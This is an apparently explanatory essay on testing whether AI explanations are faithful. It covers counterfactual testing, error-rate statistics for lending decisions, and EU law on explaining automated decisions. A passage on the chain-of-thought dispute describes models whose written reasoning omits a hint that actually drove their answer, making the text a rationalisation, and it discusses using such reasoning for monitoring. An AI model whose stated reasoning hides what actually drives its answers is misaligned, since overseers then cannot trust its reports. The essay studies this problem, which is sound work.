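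How much evidence is enough depends on who will use the explanation. The applicant needs the local claim, and a regulator comparing thousands of decisions needs the range claim. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that input-output tests measure only self-consistency doesn't undermine either claim. An engineer who plans to retrain the system or use it on a new kind of customer has more reason to care about how it reaches its decisions, since two systems that gave the same outputs on past cases may give different ones on new cases.

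### The dispute over chains of thought

The first version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. The 2026 version sorts such claims by how much depends on them, and counts 217 papers whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the chains of thought were unfaithful, including 14 of the 35 on medicine. GPT-4o did the sorting, mostly from extracts. The paper argues that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation without further verification. It requires the chain to include all the causally important factors, but not every internal computation.

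In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava replied with their distinction between incomplete and false explanations. When they attached hint-influenced reasoning to the original question, they also compared two routes by which the hint can affect the answer. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives that question and that reasoning text. Then

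- direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, even if it never mentioned it. In small models, the direct effect was generally larger when a hidden tag gave the answer, and the indirect effect when black squares marked it. The text was therefore closer to a rationalisation in the first case and did more of the work in the second.

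They also decoded some of the models' internal activity into words. Words from the hint, such as "professor", appeared in the decoded activity at certain points in chains of thought that never mentioned the hint, often near "however" or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that the hint could be active while the model wrote, but not how often it was, because they examined only the places where such words appeared.

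In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but call any notable degree of unfaithfulness a dangerous risk. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they too recommend combining chains of thought with other methods. Barez and colleagues support using chains of thought for monitoring, and describe one that hides a shortcut as "lossy, not false".

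They still disagree about whether an explanation is unfaithful if it omits a decisive influence. Text that doesn't mention a hint could still have helped to produce the answer, which is part of the process claim. But the omission counts against the local claim, because removing the hint changes the answer.

### Stating a claim that others can check

"Our explanations are 99% faithful" is not a claim that anyone can check. Suppose the lender's explanations all take the form "an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan", with a different figure for each applicant. A checkable claim would include these details:

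| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | 300 people chosen at random from everyone refused a personal loan in October 2026 | Mortgage applicants might get different results |
| Kind of edit | Income raised to the stated figure, with nothing else changed | This test can't find influences that the explanation omits |
| Generator | A program that changes one number in the application form | A language model might also change the wording |
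| Error rate | None of the 300 refused again, so a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence | "No failures" means little without the number of tests |
| Version and date | Version 4.2 of the lending model, tested on 10 November 2026 | An update could change the decisions |

Another tester could draw a new sample from the same applicants and see whether the result holds. The claim also prevents a common misreading, because it doesn't imply that £45,000 was the lowest sufficient income or that the applicant's religion made no difference.

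Mayne and colleagues set a good example by specifying the datasets and the edits and giving an interval for each error rate. They report that 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations were highly misleading (95% interval 7.0% to 8.5%), compared with 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's (5.7% to 7.1%). These rates apply to those model versions on those datasets, so a lender couldn't assume the same rates for its own customers.

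### What 300 clean tests show

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 tests would all pass only 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees no failures can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The exact limit is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A few failures don't make the result useless, but they raise the limit. With one failure in 300 it is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

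The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the tester makes ten edits to each of 30 applications, and all ten tend to pass or fail together. The evidence is then closer to that from 30 tests than from 300, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a language model judges the results and catches only half the failures, the limit for 300 independent tests roughly doubles to 2%.

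### Rare and adversarial cases

The 1% limit is an average over the people in the sample. Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a small religious minority. A random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and three passed tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% within that group. If half of the explanations given to its members were false, the overall failure rate would be 0.5%, and 300 random tests would all pass 22% of the time.

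Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, warn that strong average performance can hide systematic errors in particular subgroups. They measure the gap as

gap = highest error in any subgroup − lowest error in any subgroup

A lender could apply this to its explanations by drawing a separate sample from each group. It would need 300 tests without a failure on members of the religious minority to establish the 1% limit for that group alone. This approach works only for groups that someone thinks to examine, and Malarkkan and colleagues caution that some relevant factors may remain unobserved.

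Random testing provides even less protection against someone who is looking for a failure. A meaningless string of characters might get any loan approved, but ordinary applications would almost never contain it, so the lender could pass a million random tests. An attacker needs to find the string only once. A tester has to search for such cases deliberately, for example with a program that keeps modifying inputs to try to make the explanation fail. But an unsuccessful search doesn't give a percentage like the 1% limit, because a better search might have succeeded. A guarantee for the worst case requires either a mathematical proof or a set of inputs small enough to test completely, like the 8,100 sums.

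### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The credit company Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit was very good.

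The Austrian court handling her case saw the problem that counterfactual testing addresses. It asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to determine whether the decision was actually based on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could supply incorrect information. An expert appointed by the court had proposed giving her the formula, her own values and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, which would have let her compare her treatment with other real cases.

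The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling permits counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them.

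The judgment doesn't require anyone to test an explanation either. The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be true, and a company that gave a false counterfactual would presumably not comply. But the Court did not adopt the Austrian court's suggestion that the information must let her verify this herself. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

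Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly and adversely affects the person. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 86 doesn't require a counterfactual or a test of whether the explanation is accurate.

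It is less certain when this right takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main obligations for those systems, so it is debatable whether the delay covers it. A rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 from December 2027 on either reading, but before then might have to argue that it already applies.
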